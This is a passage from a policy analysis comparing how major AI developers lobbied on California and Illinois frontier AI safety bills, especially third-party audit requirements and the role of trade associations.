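The institute is not a neutral judge. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that it has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risks and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. One of the seven reviewers is Sneha Revanur, whose group Encode campaigned for SB 53. When Newsom signed the bill, she said she was proud to have worked on it with him and Wiener. Revanur knows the subject well, but she was assessing companies that had opposed her campaign.

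The judgement that Google was uncooperative is also weakly supported. For SB 53, the index cites only TechNet's opposition and doesn't mention that TechNet would have dropped it in return for amendments. "Uncommunicative" would be a safer description of Google's conduct on the bill.

### What might explain the differences

Business models explain some of the companies' complaints but not their overall positions. Meta's 2024 letter fits its dependence on open models well, and Google's cloud business gave it a reason to dislike SB 1047's customer checks. But Anthropic and OpenAI both sold access to closed models in 2024 and still disagreed about SB 1047. Anthropic also opposed the customer checks, although it didn't run a large cloud business.

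Ownership doesn't explain much of the difference between Google's and Anthropic's positions. THE Journal describes Anthropic as backed by Amazon and Alphabet, so Google's parent had a financial stake in a company that was far friendlier to SB 1047 than Google was. There is no sign that the investment changed either company's lobbying.

A company that already has a safety framework should find a law requiring one easier to accept. This may help explain why all four companies were less hostile in 2025 than in 2024, although most of the change may be because SB 53 was a much weaker bill than SB 1047. Having a framework cannot explain why the companies' positions differed. Amodei wrote in his letter that Google and OpenAI, like Anthropic, already had similar protocols, and Meta had also published a framework by 2025.

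The companies' positions on audits match their existing practices more closely. The Future of Life Institute says Anthropic's framework commits to third-party audits, while Google DeepMind has no internal or external audit mechanism. It recommends that Meta create one. A law requiring audits would therefore mean a bigger change for Google and Meta than for Anthropic. OpenAI is harder to fit into this pattern, because it came to support compulsory audits after a year of asking states to defer to federal testing.

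Political strategy best explains OpenAI's record. It opposed state regulation while federal legislation looked possible, then embraced similar state laws when Congress stalled, and Lehane has described that plan openly. Anthropic has been more consistent on substance, accepting rules based on disclosure and resisting rules that let officials judge a framework before harm occurs. It also has a political strategy, and the index reports that it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation.

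The evidence fits more than one explanation for why Google was vocal in 2024 and silent afterwards. SB 53 threatened it less than SB 1047 had, and it may also prefer to let trade associations take the criticism. Probably only Google's private communications would show which mattered more.

### Illinois's SB 315

Illinois gave the four companies another chance to take a position in 2026. Its SB 315 uses the same basic template as SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act but adds compulsory third-party audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). From 1 January 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have complied with the law. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July, making Illinois the first state with such a requirement (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

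In April, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI backed a different Illinois bill, SB 3444. The bill would have shielded frontier developers from liability for 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or for more than $1 billion in property damage, even if a model helped someone make a biological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic opposed it and called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

Both companies then supported SB 315. Capitol News Illinois reported that Anthropic had earlier favoured a stricter bill that also required child protection plans for some chatbots. The stricter bill's Senate sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, moved to SB 315 after negotiations with interested groups over their "recommendations and red lines".

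OpenAI's support was new and fairly specific. *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern* (The Center Square, 2026) quotes Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, as saying that laws like this one are creating "a de facto nationwide approach" in the absence of federal action. After the signing, an OpenAI opinion piece in the Daily Herald called the audits the law's most significant addition and said the company had engaged with legislators while they wrote the bill.

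OpenAI supports state laws only within limits. In his July article, Lehane listed safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits as the essential elements, and warned states against "policy creep" beyond them. He also didn't want states to manage national security risks or carry out highly technical reviews. OpenAI could therefore support SB 315 and still oppose a bill like SB 1047. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute were suspicious of the change and accused OpenAI of backtracking on Illinois legislation within a month.

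On 9 September 2026, OpenAI also backed AI audits in California, endorsing SB 813, on independent risk assessments, and AB 1405, on standards for AI auditors, according to Forkast.

Google and Meta have no known statements of their own on SB 315. The Future of Life Institute's entry for each company lists only the opposition of CCIA, which both belong to. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, also names NetChoice and Chamber of Progress, both backed by Google, as opponents. It repeats the mistaken claim that New York passed an audit requirement and then removed it. Capitol News Illinois reported that TechNet, another association Google belongs to, still had concerns about the audits after the Senate passed the bill 52 to 5.

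In a letter of 5 June, CCIA (2026) asked Pritzker for a veto because no recognised standards, licences or oversight existed for companies that audit frontier developers. Virginia had decided to study whether such a system was feasible before requiring anyone to use it, and CCIA wanted Illinois to do the same. NetChoice (2026) added that the bill used terms such as "unreasonable catastrophic risk" that neither companies nor auditors could measure.

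NetChoice's point is fair, since an auditor can't check compliance with a standard that nobody can define. CCIA's point is weaker. Scott Weiser of the Secure AI Project, which supported the bill, told legislators that specialist firms already evaluate AI systems and that large accounting firms could do so too. Much of an audit would involve checking whether a company had done what it promised, which is closer to ordinary compliance work than to measuring how dangerous a model is. Companies also have little reason to start auditing businesses before there is demand for audits.

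Nor was CCIA's objection only about time to prepare. In 2025 it had opposed SB 53's audits, which would not have started until 2030.

In its letter to Pritzker, CCIA objected only to SB 315's audits, and not to the bill's safety frameworks, 72-hour deadline for incident reports or whistleblower protections. Google has not said whether it shares its association's view. If it does, it has come to accept most of what SB 53 introduced but wants to avoid an outside check on whether it complies.
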